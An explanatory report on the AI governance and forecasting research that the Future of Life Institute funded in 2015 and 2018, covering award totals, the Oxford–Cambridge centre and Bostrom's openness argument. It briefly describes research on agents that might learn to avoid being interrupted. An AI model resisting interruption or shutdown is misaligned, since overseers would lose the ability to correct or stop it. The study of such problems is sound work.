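# AI governance and strategy research funded by the Future of Life Institute's 2015 and 2018 grant rounds

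## The two grant rounds and the place they gave to policy

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US non-profit that tries to steer powerful technologies towards good uses and away from catastrophe. The people who founded it in 2014 include Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and FLI's president; Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype; and Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz. In 2015 and 2018, FLI held open competitions for research grants on keeping artificial intelligence (AI) safe and beneficial. Most of the money went to computer scientists, but some went to lawyers, economists, philosophers, forecasters and scholars of international politics, who studied what governments, companies and researchers should do about AI and how much time they had to do it.

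Both competitions go back to January 2015, when FLI, then about a year old and with no paid staff, held a conference in Puerto Rico called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". That month it also issued an open letter arguing that AI's success had made research on its robustness and social benefit urgent as well as worthwhile. Research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed it, as did the founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Elon Musk said these signatures were his reason for committing $10 million to a research programme. According to its *Grants Timeline* (2015), FLI released its request for proposals (RFP), the document in which a funder describes what it will pay for and how it will choose, on 22 January.

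Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, joined as a second funder in the spring and eventually added $1,186,000. *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), published by GiveWell, the charity evaluator that housed the foundation at the time, explains why. Musk had capped his contribution to this first round at $6 million. Howie Lempel, the programme officer, read the first batch of proposals with Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser and later a founder of Anthropic, and they concluded that $6 million would leave promising work unfunded. In May they told FLI to expect at least $1 million more, and they set the exact sum after sitting in on the review panel's last meeting in late June.

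FLI also had to pay out Musk's money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. Because a one-year project could draw only on the first year's allowance, FLI could not spend its whole budget if it funded any short projects. Open Philanthropy's money had no such restriction. Lempel also persuaded a number of applicants to spread their work over a longer period, and in a later review Open Philanthropy judged that about ten projects would probably have lost some value if he had not reworked their budgets.

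### Technical questions and governance questions

Technical AI safety is computer-science research on making AI systems do what their designers and users intend. Percy Liang of Stanford, one of the 2015 winners, gave the example of a self-driving car that performs well in most conditions but may fail arbitrarily badly in a natural disaster. The car cannot detect that the assumptions behind its training no longer hold. Fixing this requires a better learning algorithm or a way for the system to detect conditions it can't handle, and researchers can test either one on a computer.

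Even if a self-driving car works exactly as its makers intended, somebody has to decide who pays when it injures a pedestrian, and whether a national standard should fix how it weighs a small chance of hurting a person against certain damage to property. FLI's 2015 call included versions of both questions. They belong to AI governance, the study and design of the norms, policies and institutions that shape how AI is developed and used, and answering them takes evidence from law, politics and the behaviour of firms. AI strategy covers the underlying questions of how advanced AI may arrive, who will build it, and what the various actors should do about it. One 2015 grantee, Katja Grace, looked for sudden jumps in the history of other technologies to judge whether AI progress is likely to include any. Much policy depends on forecasts of this kind, because a regulator can wait for evidence if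 they expect two decades of gradual improvement, but not if they expect a jump.

FLI labelled the whole programme "AI safety", including the policy work, so readers of its list of awards have to separate the policy grants from the rest themselves.

### The 2015 call

The Future of Life Institute's call for proposals, *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), offered two kinds of award. A project grant, of roughly $100,000 to $500,000, would pay a small group of collaborators for up to three years of focused research. A center grant, of roughly $500,000 to $1.5 million, would pay for founding a research centre, possibly across several institutions, which would direct its own research and pass money on to others.

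FLI invited center grants on only one topic, AI policy including forecasting. This restriction did more for policy than anything else in either call, because it reserved the largest awards for a subject that had few established researchers and would have struggled to compete with computer science proposals.

Applicants first had to map the possible policies. These could operate at the global, national or organisational level, range from mandatory regulation to industry guidelines, and target software, hardware, projects or individuals. Applicants then had to choose criteria for judging a policy. FLI suggested considering whether anyone can verify compliance and enforce the policy, how far it reduces risk, whether it stifles desirable technology, whether governments or firms would adopt it, and whether it can adapt as circumstances change. Finally, applicants had to compare the policies, which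 FLI expected to be most of the work and to include detailed forecasts of how AI would develop under each option.

A compulsory national register of large computing facilities illustrates the intended method. It is national, mandatory and aimed at hardware. It would probably do well on verifiability, since big buildings full of chips are hard to hide, and worse on adaptability, since the amount of hardware that a dangerous system needs may fall. A competent policy analyst could answer these first two questions. Most of the money was supposed to go to the third, whether the register is better than alternatives such as a voluntary code among laboratories. To answer it, the centre would have to predict how the laboratories would respond to each policy over decades, and nobody in 2015 had a record of making such predictions well.

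FLI gave a longer and looser list of topics for project grants, under four headings: computer science, law and ethics, economics, and education and outreach. The legal topics included liability for autonomous systems and a possible ban on some autonomous weapons. The economics topics included forecasting the labour market and how a society with little employment could flourish. Policy and forecasting had no heading of their own here. Small teams with forecasting projects had to rely on a general rule that FLI would consider any project focused on making AI more robust or beneficial, and three such teams won grants.

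FLI rated proposals by expected positive impact per dollar and gave priority to work that would still matter if AI became far more capable. It also warned that a good candidate for its money would "generally not be a good candidate" for funding from the US National Science Foundation, the defence research agency DARPA or a corporate laboratory.

Selection ran in two stages:

1. By 1 March 2015 applicants sent a short summary (300 to 500 words for a project, 500 to 1,000 for a centre), a rough budget and a CV. A panel that FLI had assembled screened these and invited the best applicants, around 21 March, to write a full proposal.
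2. By 17 May the invited applicants sent up to 15 pages of research plan, or 20 for a centre, with a detailed budget. Outside experts reviewed these in confidence, and a second panel ranked them and adjusted budgets.

FLI announced the results on 1 July. Tegmark (2015) reported in *And the winners are…* that 37 teams had won from almost 300 proposals, or about one in eight. They received 32 project grants, the one center grant, and four awards for conferences and education, which FLI had not announced as a category in the call. Formally, FLI only recommended the grants. The money was in a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which held the gift and paid it out on such recommendations.

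Open Philanthropy was pleased with the panel's choices and thought it had favoured neither mainstream academics nor the existing circle of AI safety researchers. It did have complaints about the process. Some applicants could not tell which research was eligible. FLI also told finalists, on the advice of its first-round reviewers, that requests below $100,000 stood a better chance, although the call had given that figure as the approximate minimum. Open Philanthropy suspected this pressure helped drive some strong proposals from leading institutions out of the competition. The pressure may also explain why several awards outside computer science were so small, among them $69,000 for a conference on the future of work.

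The circle of people involved was small too. GiveWell disclosed that Daniel Dewey, who was "highly involved in administering the RFP", was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford. The center grant went to a joint Oxford–Cambridge proposal led by FHI's director, Nick Bostrom. Outside reviewers and a panel assessed the proposals, and the disclosure contains no sign that Dewey influenced the decision. In 2015 it would have been hard to find anyone who knew the subject well enough to run the competition and had no ties to the likely applicants.

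### The 2018 call

The second call, the Future of Life Institute's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017), came out on 20 December 2017 and was much narrower. FLI argued that AI safety had gained institutions and funders since 2015, but that many of them worked on short-term problems and few resources went to problems that would matter if researchers reached the field's original goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI). FLI defined AGI as AI that can outperform humans on all cognitive tasks, or learn to. Every proposal therefore had to concern AGI directly or explain why it was a necessary stepping stone to safe AGI.

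This condition applied to policy work as much as to computer science. Policy researchers who wanted funding in 2018 had to write about governing a technology that did not exist. In 2015 FLI had funded a study of trading algorithms in financial markets and another of weapons that already had some autonomous functions. Both would have had difficulty getting a grant three years later.

FLI also dropped the center grants and offered only project grants, of roughly $50,000 to $400,000. It discouraged grantees from passing money on to others. No part of the new call matched the three policy questions of 2015. FLI described its focus as "technical research or other projects" that would make AI beneficial, and it based its suggested topics on the ideas of technical AI safety researchers. Open Philanthropy separately gave FLI $100,000, mainly to organise a request for proposals for technical research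 on the risks of advanced AI. That purpose fits this second round, whose call also used the word "technical".

The procedure hardly changed. Short proposals were due on 25 February 2018, FLI planned to invite full proposals on 23 March, and those were due by 20 May. FLI added one criterion, engagement of communities such as researchers outside North America and Europe, and said that a committee would review each multi-year grant annually and might cut it, enlarge it or end it. On 25 July, FLI named ten winners, all paid from Musk's original pledge (Conn, 2018, *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*). In the same article, Viktoriya Krakovna, another of FLI's founders, described the round as focused on "AGI safety and strategy", a phrase more welcoming to non-technical work than anything in the call.

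### What FLI expected to spend

In both calls, FLI gave a rough forecast of how it would divide the money, but warned that the actual split would depend on the quality of applications. For 2015 it expected about 50% to go to computer science, 20% to policy, 15% to law, ethics and economics, and 15% to education. For 2018 it expected about 70% to go to computer science and closely related technical fields, and 30% to all other fields, including economics, law, ethics, sociology, policy, education and outreach.

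The non-technical share thus fell from half to under a third, and policy no longer had its own budget category. In 2015, policy's share was a fifth of the $6 million FLI planned to spend, or $1.2 million, enough for a mid-sized centre. In 2018, the non-technical share was 30 per cent of the $2 million FLI spent, or $600,000. This had to cover all the listed fields, and a single grant could reach $400,000.

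### Which totals are right

Two totals circulate for each round, and for 2015 both come from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). In its July 2015 announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, FLI said it planned to award about $7 million. It had just under $7.2 million available, with $6 million from Musk and $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy. On its page about the finished programme, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, FLI wrote that it had awarded $6.5 million to 37 researchers. The $6.5 million total is the better figure for what FLI awarded, because the $7 million was a plan made before the checks required for payment. Many writers still use the larger figure, so the shares below are calculated from both totals.

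The "$11M" in that headline is the size of the whole programme, Musk's $10 million plus Open Philanthropy's addition. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives $2.9 million as its spending on projects in 2015, but that covers only one calendar year, and FLI paid its grants out over three.

The ten 2018 awards that Conn listed add up to $2,000,036, so $2 million is the correct figure for the round as FLI announced it. A total of about $1.8 million either leaves something out or counts something other than the recommended awards. Because the grants were subject to annual reviews, payments could have been lower than the recommended amounts.

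Together the two rounds used about $8 million of Musk's $10 million. In 2015 FLI had talked of spending the $4 million left after the first round on the areas that proved most promising, and the second round used half of that.

### The awards and their share of the money

In this report, an award counts as governance or strategy research if the project's main question is what people, firms or governments should do about AI, or when and how advanced AI will arrive. It does not count if its main product is an algorithm, a system or a theory of how machines behave, even if the subject sounds ethical or economic.

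The rule excludes Vincent Conitzer's and Francesca Rossi's 2015 projects, which aimed to build moral judgement into software, and David Parkes's, which applied the economics of incentives to the design of systems with many AIs. It also excludes James Miller's 2018 guide to utility functions, the mathematical descriptions of preference that economists use, because he wrote it for theorists who study how an AGI would behave. Two 2015 education awards, for a reasoning workshop for AI students and a summer programme for gifted schoolchildren, are excluded as well. Bart Selman's 2015 grant of about $25,000 is harder to classify. He asked how fast AI might move beyond the human level, which is a strategy question, but planned to answer it with computational complexity theory, which is computer science. It is excluded here, which makes little difference because the grant was small.

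The narrow version of the rule covers only policy and strategy. The wide version also covers law, ethics and economics, with liability and autonomous weapons under law and ethics, as in the headings of FLI's 2015 call.

| Round and rule | Lead researcher | Title | Amount | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, narrow | Nick Bostrom | Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence | $1,500,000 | Which policies would reduce the long-term risks of AI and increase its benefits? |
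| 2015, narrow | Katja Grace | AI Impacts | $49,310 | When will human-level AI arrive, and will progress come in jumps? |
| 2015, narrow | Seth Baum | Evaluation of Safe Development Pathways for Artificial Superintelligence | $100,000 | By what steps could people build superintelligence, and which actions would make it safer? |
| 2015, narrow | Owen Cotton-Barratt | Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety | about $120,000 | Which safety work should come first, given doubt about when AI will arrive? |
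| 2015, wide | Heather Roff | Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control | about $135,000 | What counts as meaningful human control of a weapon? |
| 2015, wide | Peter Asaro | Regulating Autonomous Artificial Agents | $116,974 | Who is liable when an autonomous system does harm? |
| 2015, wide | Michael Wooldridge | Towards a Code of Ethics for AI Research | about $125,000 | What should a code of ethics for AI researchers contain? |
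| 2015, wide | Wendell Wallach | Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of Autonomous Machines | $180,000 | How can separate fields work together on keeping autonomous machines controllable? |
| 2015, wide | Michael Webb | Optimal Transition to the AI Economy | about $75,000 | How should taxes and subsidies change as the economy automates? |
| 2015, wide | Moshe Vardi | Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work | $69,000 | What will AI do to jobs, and what should policymakers hear about it? |
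| 2015, wide | Michael Wellman | Understanding and Mitigating AI Threats to the Financial System | about $200,000 | Can trading algorithms destabilise markets, and which rules would prevent it? |
| 2018, narrow | Allan Dafoe | Governance of AI Programme | $276,000 | Which institutions does the safe development of AGI require? |
| 2018, narrow | The Anh Han | Incentives for Safety Agreement Compliance in AI Race | $224,747 | Which incentives make competing developers keep to safety agreements? |

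The amounts for the center grant, the two conference awards and the 2018 grants come from FLI's announcements. Baum's comes from FLI's grant page, *Evaluation of Safe Development Pathways for Artificial Superintelligence*. Grace (2015) reported her own award in *New funding for AI Impacts*, and Asaro's appears in Stanford CIS's *Elon Musk Hopes These Researchers Can Save Us from Superintelligent AI*. The five amounts marked "about" are estimates. If all five were wrong by $20,000 in the same direction, the 2015 shares would change by about 1.5 percentage points.

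Under the narrow rule, the 2015 policy awards come to roughly $1.77 million, which is 25% of the round if the total was $7 million and 27% if it was $6.5 million. Under the wide rule, they come to about $2.67 million, or 38% to 41%. Many people would readily call Roff's weapons project and Asaro's liability project policy work, and including them in the narrow count would raise its share to around 30%.

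For 2018 both rules give $500,747 of $2,000,036, or about 25%. The abstracts in the Future of Life Institute's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program* contain no project on law, ethics or the economic effects of AI that would add to the count. Including Miller's guide because an economist wrote it would raise the share to 29%.

Policy received a quarter of the 2015 money or slightly more, compared with the fifth FLI had forecast. Law, ethics and economics received 13% or 14%, close to the forecast of 15%. The two purely educational awards received about 3%, against a forecast of 15% for education, and most of the difference went to computer science.

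On the narrow count, policy and strategy received a quarter of the money in both rounds, but the amount fell from $1.77 million ($2.67 million on the wide count) to $0.5 million. Bostrom's center grant, the largest the call allowed, made up 85% of the narrow 2015 sum. Without that grant and the conference and education awards, policy and strategy's share of project funding rose from 5% or 6% in 2015 to 25% in 2018. Dafoe's 2018 grant was larger than the 2015 grants to Grace, Baum and Cotton-Barratt combined, and it tied for the largest of its round with Marcus Hutter's, on the mathematical theory of controlling a superintelligent agent. Most of the 2015 policy money came from a category FLI had reserved for it. In 2018 there was no such category, and two governance proposals won grants in direct competition with technical ones.

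## The Oxford–Cambridge Strategic AI Research Centre, funded in 2015

The $1.5 million center grant went to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 and directed it until it closed. His 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* had brought the dangers of advanced AI to a wide public. He applied jointly with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which studies threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Sandberg, a long-serving member of FHI, calls the two "sibling institutes" in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, had helped set up CSER in 2012 and became its first executive director.

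### Policy before the technology

The applicants made their case for the centre in a 190-word summary for the Future of Life Institute, *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy*. They argued that governments had often made policy for nuclear fission and other powerful technologies only after engineers had put them to use, and that this delay had created catastrophic risks. Superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in most fields, could do harm because irresponsible governments and other "bad actors" misused it, or because its unprecedented capability made it dangerous in itself. Safety strategies might take decades to implement, so people had to develop them before anyone could build such a system. The centre would therefore formulate, analyse and test policies for governments and industry leaders to adopt.

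Scholars can draft and compare policies for a technology that doesn't exist, but they can't test them directly. They can only use substitutes, such as studying an earlier technology, modelling competing developers mathematically, or having people act out a scenario. Researchers at the two institutes did all of these at some point. Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, studied the development of the atomic bomb with AI in mind. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between AI projects. In 2019 Shahar Avin of CSER led a session at FHI to design *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which players explore possible AI futures. A model or a game can show that a policy fails even under favourable assumptions, but it can't show that real governments would keep to a policy.

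The comparison with fission is also incomplete, because making policy earlier helps only if people can tell early on what they will have to regulate. In 2015 nobody knew what kind of system would be dangerous, or whether a company or a state would build it.

### Who received the money

Oxford and Cambridge announced the award in July 2015 as a £1 million grant. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) both describe it as a joint award to the two institutes, and neither gives each institute's share.

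Sandberg writes that FHI researchers received $1.8 million in FLI's first round. According to the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015), two other people at FHI won grants in that round, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Owain Evans. Cotton-Barratt's was about $120,000. If Sandberg counted the whole center grant as FHI's, Evans's grant was about $180,000, an ordinary size for a project grant. If he left out a substantial Cambridge share, Evans's grant would have to be much larger. The $1.8 million total therefore fits best if Oxford held the whole center grant, though Oxford may have passed part of it on to Cambridge.

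The institutes' statements about hiring also suggest that most of the money stayed in Oxford. In July, FHI had posts open for computer scientists, machine learning researchers and policy analysts. In December, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) wrote in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* that FHI was hiring AI safety researchers and that CSER would look for an AI policy postdoc in the spring. Neither institute tied a particular post to FLI's money.

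The purpose of the grant had also widened. The applicants' summary covers only policy, as FLI's call required, but both universities announced a grant for "policy and technical research". A directory entry on femtech.health, *Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre AI Hubs*, describes the centre as having a technical and a strategic line of research. The entry is a weak source, but its text appears to come from an old FHI web page and is consistent with the hiring. If a third of the $1.5 million went to technical work, policy and strategy received 18% to 20% of the 2015 round on the narrow count, rather than 25% to 27%.

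The £1 million award was large for FHI, even if it was shared. Based on Sandberg's figures, the institute had raised a little over £4 million from its other funders between 2005 and 2016, about 60% of it from the Oxford Martin School.

### A centre or a name

Bostrom used the title of director of the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Center, and some outsiders took the centre for a separate organisation. UNSW Sydney, for example, listed it alongside FHI and CSER as a related organisation. But there is little sign that the centre was separate. Its name also varied, as FLI announced a "Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence" and sometimes added the word "Policy". FLI dates the centre's founding to 2015, while Sandberg dates it to 2016.

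*AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar, 2016), a page FLI published in September 2016, lists eight projects under way at the centre. Kumar credits only one to Cambridge, the creation of a different body, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, for which the Leverhulme Trust had already granted £10 million. She names no CSER researcher on the other seven. The "centre" seems to have been a label for extra staff and projects at two existing institutes, mainly at FHI.

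No one announced the centre's end either. FLI paid out Musk's money over three years, so if the centre drew on it evenly, it had about $500,000 a year until 2018. According to an article from that year, which FLI added to Kumar's page, the main research programme that had "evolved from this center" was the Governance of AI Programme, co-directed by Bostrom and the political scientist Allan Dafoe. The programme's beginnings already appear on the 2016 list. Carrick Flynn, a Yale law graduate who had first come to FHI as a volunteer doing office work, was helping Dafoe, then at Yale, set up a "Global Politics of AI Research Group".

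In the same 2018 article Jade Leung, a researcher in the programme, said that the team did not yet have "sufficiently robust and concrete policy recommendations for the near term". Much of its effort still went into working out which questions mattered. FLI had expected a policy centre to spend most of its money comparing policies, but three years later that comparison had hardly begun. Sandberg leaves the centre out of his account of how AI governance started at FHI. He names 2017, when Dafoe's programme began, as the year when "the field had a name, a plan, and a home at FHI".

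### What the centre produced

Kumar lists three publications that the centre reported to FLI:

- Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, asked whether AI developers should share their work.
- Ord's draft *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* compared the politics and strategy of the bomb with those of AI. It is the only reported work that takes up the proposal's own example. According to Kumar, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists had accepted it, but the version Sandberg cites came out only in 2022, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the organisation that grew out of Dafoe's programme.
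- *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and FHI's Armstrong, is about letting people interrupt a learning machine without the machine learning to avoid interruption. It drew hundreds of press articles. It is also technical AI safety, which FLI's center grants were not supposed to fund.

The centre also held two workshops. Participants at "The Control Problem of AI", held in Oxford in May 2016, discussed technical methods and geopolitics, including whether countries might develop AGI together, as they had built the International Space Station. Participants at "Policies for Responsible AI Development" classified risks and discussed international governance and surveillance.

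The openness paper's acknowledgements differ from the reports to FLI. In the 2016 version, Bostrom thanked many people but no funder. The journal version, Bostrom (2017), credits a European Research Council (ERC) grant, in a line the journal added by correction in 2019. This is probably the €2 million ERC grant that FHI held for research on uncertainty and precaution. Both funders may have a fair claim to the paper, because FHI's researchers drew on several grants at once, but it can't be counted as existing only because of FLI.

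The two institutes also produced work with a weaker connection to the grant, or none. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman wrote their race model, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2013, before the grant existed, although a journal published it only later. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by Miles Brundage, Avin and many others, is more plausibly connected to the grant. FHI held the workshop behind it in 2017, while FLI's money was still coming in, and misuse by "bad actors" was one of the dangers in the original proposal. Four CSER researchers worked on the report, so it is also the clearest joint product of the two institutes. The Cambridge group credits its partners but no funder in its entry on the report in AI: Futures and Responsibility's *Academic papers*.

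| Work | Institute | Link to the 2015 grant |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* | FHI | Reported to FLI; journal version credits the ERC |
| Ord, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* | FHI | Reported to FLI as a draft |
| Orseau and Armstrong, *Safely Interruptible Agents* | FHI and DeepMind | Reported to FLI; technical, not policy |
| Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence* | FHI | Reported to FLI as work in progress |
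| Brundage, Avin and others, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* | FHI, CSER and partners | Plausible from its timing, subject and partners |
| Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh on the rhetoric of an AI race | Cambridge | Later than the 2016 list; Ó hÉigeartaigh had been CSER's director |
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, *Racing to the Precipice* | FHI | None: written in 2013 |

### The argument about openness

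Bostrom's paper on openness is the most substantial work on Kumar's list. Bostrom knew of no earlier academic work on the question. Four months before the paper, Elon Musk and others had announced OpenAI, and Musk said at the time that the best defence against the misuse of AI was to put it into as many hands as possible. Bostrom gave reasons to doubt this while working at the centre, which Musk's donation was also helping to fund.

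Bostrom uses "openness" to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing freely on algorithms and ideas. Google and Facebook already published a good deal in 2016, but a laboratory could be even more open. Bostrom gives the example of running webcams so that outsiders could follow its meetings.

Bostrom finds the short-term case for openness straightforward. Serving an extra user of existing software costs almost nothing, so free release spreads current techniques faster. Over a period long enough for new research, the effect is less clear, because a firm that can't keep its ideas secret earns less from them and may invest less. Some incentives would remain. A mining company that invents a better way to extract ore still profits from its own ore even if competitors copy the method, and laboratories that let researchers publish find it easier to hire good ones. Bostrom concludes that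 one laboratory's decision to be more open would probably speed up progress, while a rule forcing openness on everyone could have either effect. He also thinks faster progress would be good over this period, because he expects the economic gains to outweigh harms such as surveillance, new weapons and lost jobs.

For the long term he considers two problems. The control problem is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people who hold such systems to use them for the common good. His main argument concerns the control problem, and it goes like this:

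1. If all developers have the same algorithms and code, they differ only in computing power and data. More of them will therefore be close to the front when advanced AI arrives.
2. A leader with rivals close behind can't afford to stop. Suppose a control method takes six months of work after the rest of the system is finished. A developer who does that work may hand the lead to someone who skips it.
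3. A leader can't afford a handicap either. If a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, the careful developer loses.
4. The more competitors there are, the likelier it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards, and the harder it is for all of them to agree to wait.

The last step can have a large effect. In a hypothetical case where each competitor independently has a 10% chance of being reckless, the chance that at least one is reckless is 27% with three competitors and 88% with twenty.

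Bostrom gives less weight to the possibility that openness speeds up AI as a whole, because he expects the effect to be modest. Whether faster progress is good also depends on how much one values future generations. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so someone who cares mainly about people now alive may want superintelligence soon, in the hope that it would save some of them. Someone who gives future generations equal weight will care more about avoiding a catastrophe, and faster development leaves less time to prepare.

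Bostrom also sees the involvement of outsiders as an advantage of openness. Developers get constant feedback on what their system can do but little on whether it is safe, so they can deceive themselves more easily about its safety, and outside experts may correct them. If a laboratory convincingly commits to sharing the benefits, its rivals also have less reason to race.

Bostrom favours openness about safety methods and about a developer's goals. He thinks openness about capabilities has mixed effects, since it helps society to prepare but may intensify a race. Sharing code and science has clear benefits while advanced AI is far off but becomes dangerous when advanced AI is near, so a laboratory might share them at first and stop later. He notes that if a laboratory can stop sharing at the critical moment, nobody has reason to believe its promise to share.

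The main objection is that a lead that gives a careful developer time to pause also gives an ambitious one time to take control. In *Clopen AI*, which FLI published a few months later, Krakovna (2016) called Bostrom's paper thorough but wrote that many people are "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to create AGI and determine its values.

Bostrom's first reply is that some concentration may be desirable. He would like to see a "singleton", a world order that can settle its major disputes at the highest level, because some future technology may favour attack over defence. A singleton need not mean rule by a small group. If a cheap engineered microbe could devastate the environment and no one could defend against it, every additional independent actor with access to the technology would make a release more likely.

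His other reply is that openness may not spread power at all, and he uses a small model to show why. Suppose an AI requires *k* key ideas and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate *r* per year. After *y* years, a lone researcher has found a given idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*) and all of them with probability *p*^*k*. For a group of *n* people, these probabilities are *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*) and *q*^*k*. The group is therefore (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to succeed, an advantage that grows with *k*. If *ry* = 0.1, a group of ten is 6.6 times as likely as a lone researcher to succeed when one idea is needed, and about 290 times as likely when three are needed.

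If developers keep their work secret and each must make every discovery alone, large organisations have a huge advantage. If everyone shares ideas and only the last one is missing, the advantage shrinks to that 6.6, and a small team might make the decisive discovery. If computing power were the bottleneck, openness would spread power less randomly, but it would favour those who are already rich and powerful.

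These replies weaken the objection but don't remove it. Bostrom's conclusion on the control problem depends on a leader with a comfortable margin choosing to pause. He shows that close competition takes away the option to pause, but not that such a leader would use it. He also concedes in a footnote that close competition looks better to someone who cares mainly about people alive today, because it makes a wide distribution of the benefits more likely, and getting some share matters far more to each person than getting a large one.

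Bostrom thanked DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, for comments and discussion on the paper. They had to make such decisions themselves. Openness in AI became a public controversy after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and in 2023 GovAI published a report on open-sourcing highly capable models, which Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote.

### Malicious use, races and policy goals

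Brundage, Avin and their co-authors looked at much nearer dangers. They came from FHI, CSER, OpenAI, the Center for a New American Security (a Washington think tank) and other organisations, and included Dario Amodei, Open Philanthropy's adviser on the 2015 round. They divided the threats into digital, physical and political security, with examples such as automated hacking, drone attacks and faked video. They expected AI to make familiar attacks cheaper and so more common, and to make some new ones possible. They also suggested that researchers consider whether to publish risky work in full straight away, which applies Bostrom's question about openness to present-day hackers and criminals.

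This report had the clearest route into policy of any work in the table. In 2019 Avin and Haydn Belfield of CSER used it as the basis for recommendations on technical and governance measures for trustworthy systems, which they submitted to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. Sandberg twice calls the report influential. It is his own institute's work, but the submission is evidence that doesn't depend on his judgement.

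Bostrom had asked what makes a race between developers dangerous. In 2018, Stephen Cave, who ran the Leverhulme centre, and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of a race is dangerous too, because it encourages developers and governments to cut corners on safety and raises the risk of conflict. They also looked for ways of describing AI development that would encourage cooperation. Their paper came out of Cambridge, and its only connection to FLI's funding is that Ó hÉigeartaigh had led one of the two host institutes.

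*Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence* (2016), a paper on policy goals, comes closest to the subject of the 2015 proposal. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn asked which features would distinguish superintelligence from other policy issues, and which considerations therefore deserve extra weight. They left the design of concrete policies for later. In the terms of FLI's call, the paper covers criteria for judging policies but does not compare policies. The collaboration probably mattered more than the text, because Dafoe moved to Oxford in 2017 and took charge of FHI's governance work.

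### What became of the two institutes

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) soon had much larger funders than FLI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1,620,452 in general support, which the institute welcomed because it would make FHI less dependent on large academic grants for fixed purposes. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave another £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which FHI belonged. FHI grew to about 40 people, and the governance programme became its largest team.

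A large part of the 2018 grant remained unspent. According to Sandberg, the Faculty had little capacity to process appointments, and from 2020 it stopped FHI from hiring or raising funds. He recounts that FHI staff once had to read and write 308 emails to get a small grant paid into the institute's account after the funder and the university had approved it. Dafoe's team left the university in 2021 and became the independent GovAI. Other researchers also left. In late 2023 the Faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames the Faculty's bureaucracy for a "gradual suffocation", but his account and FHI's closing statement both come from the institute's side of the dispute.

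In the 2018 round, FLI gave Cambridge another grant, for a project on the different forms AGI might take and the risks of each. This report counts that project as technical. In early 2025, ten years after the center grant, Avin and Belfield were still on the staff of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which had a new director, Matthew Connelly. CSER and the Leverhulme centre now run a joint programme, AI: Futures and Responsibility, which studies the long-term effects of AI and works with policymakers. Its researchers have published on AI and competition law, the governance of computing power, and international institutions for AI.

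Oxford also has a new group, the AI Governance Initiative at the Oxford Martin School, which was FHI's first funder. The initiative's *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* lists a mathematician and a computer scientist among the new postdoctoral researchers, as well as a new group of doctoral students in "technical AI governance".

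## Forecasting and risk models: Katja Grace, Seth Baum and Owen Cotton-Barratt

The 2015 project grants to Katja Grace, Seth Baum and Owen Cotton-Barratt funded work to estimate when advanced AI might arrive, how it might go wrong and what to do first. Together, the grants totaled less than a fifth of the Oxford–Cambridge center grant. All three researchers had very little data.

### Brain hardware and sudden jumps

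Grace leads AI Impacts, a research project that publishes articles about the future of AI for people who have to make decisions about it. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, her proposal described two lines of work already under way.

Grace compared the brain with supercomputers using traversed edges per second (TEPS), a supercomputing benchmark. The computer receives a large graph, a set of points joined by lines called edges, and is scored on how many edges it follows each second. The score therefore depends on how quickly the computer moves information around as well as how fast it does arithmetic. The measure also works for a brain if neurons are treated as the points and synapses, the connections between neurons, as the edges. For illustration, a brain with 100 trillion synapses that each carry one signal per second would score 100 trillion TEPS. Researchers can then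 estimate when computers will reach the brain's score from how fast they are improving on the benchmark.

Grace cautioned that this shows when hardware could replicate the brain "given the right software". The software might take decades longer, or it might need much less hardware than a brain does, so the estimate sets neither an earliest nor a latest possible date.

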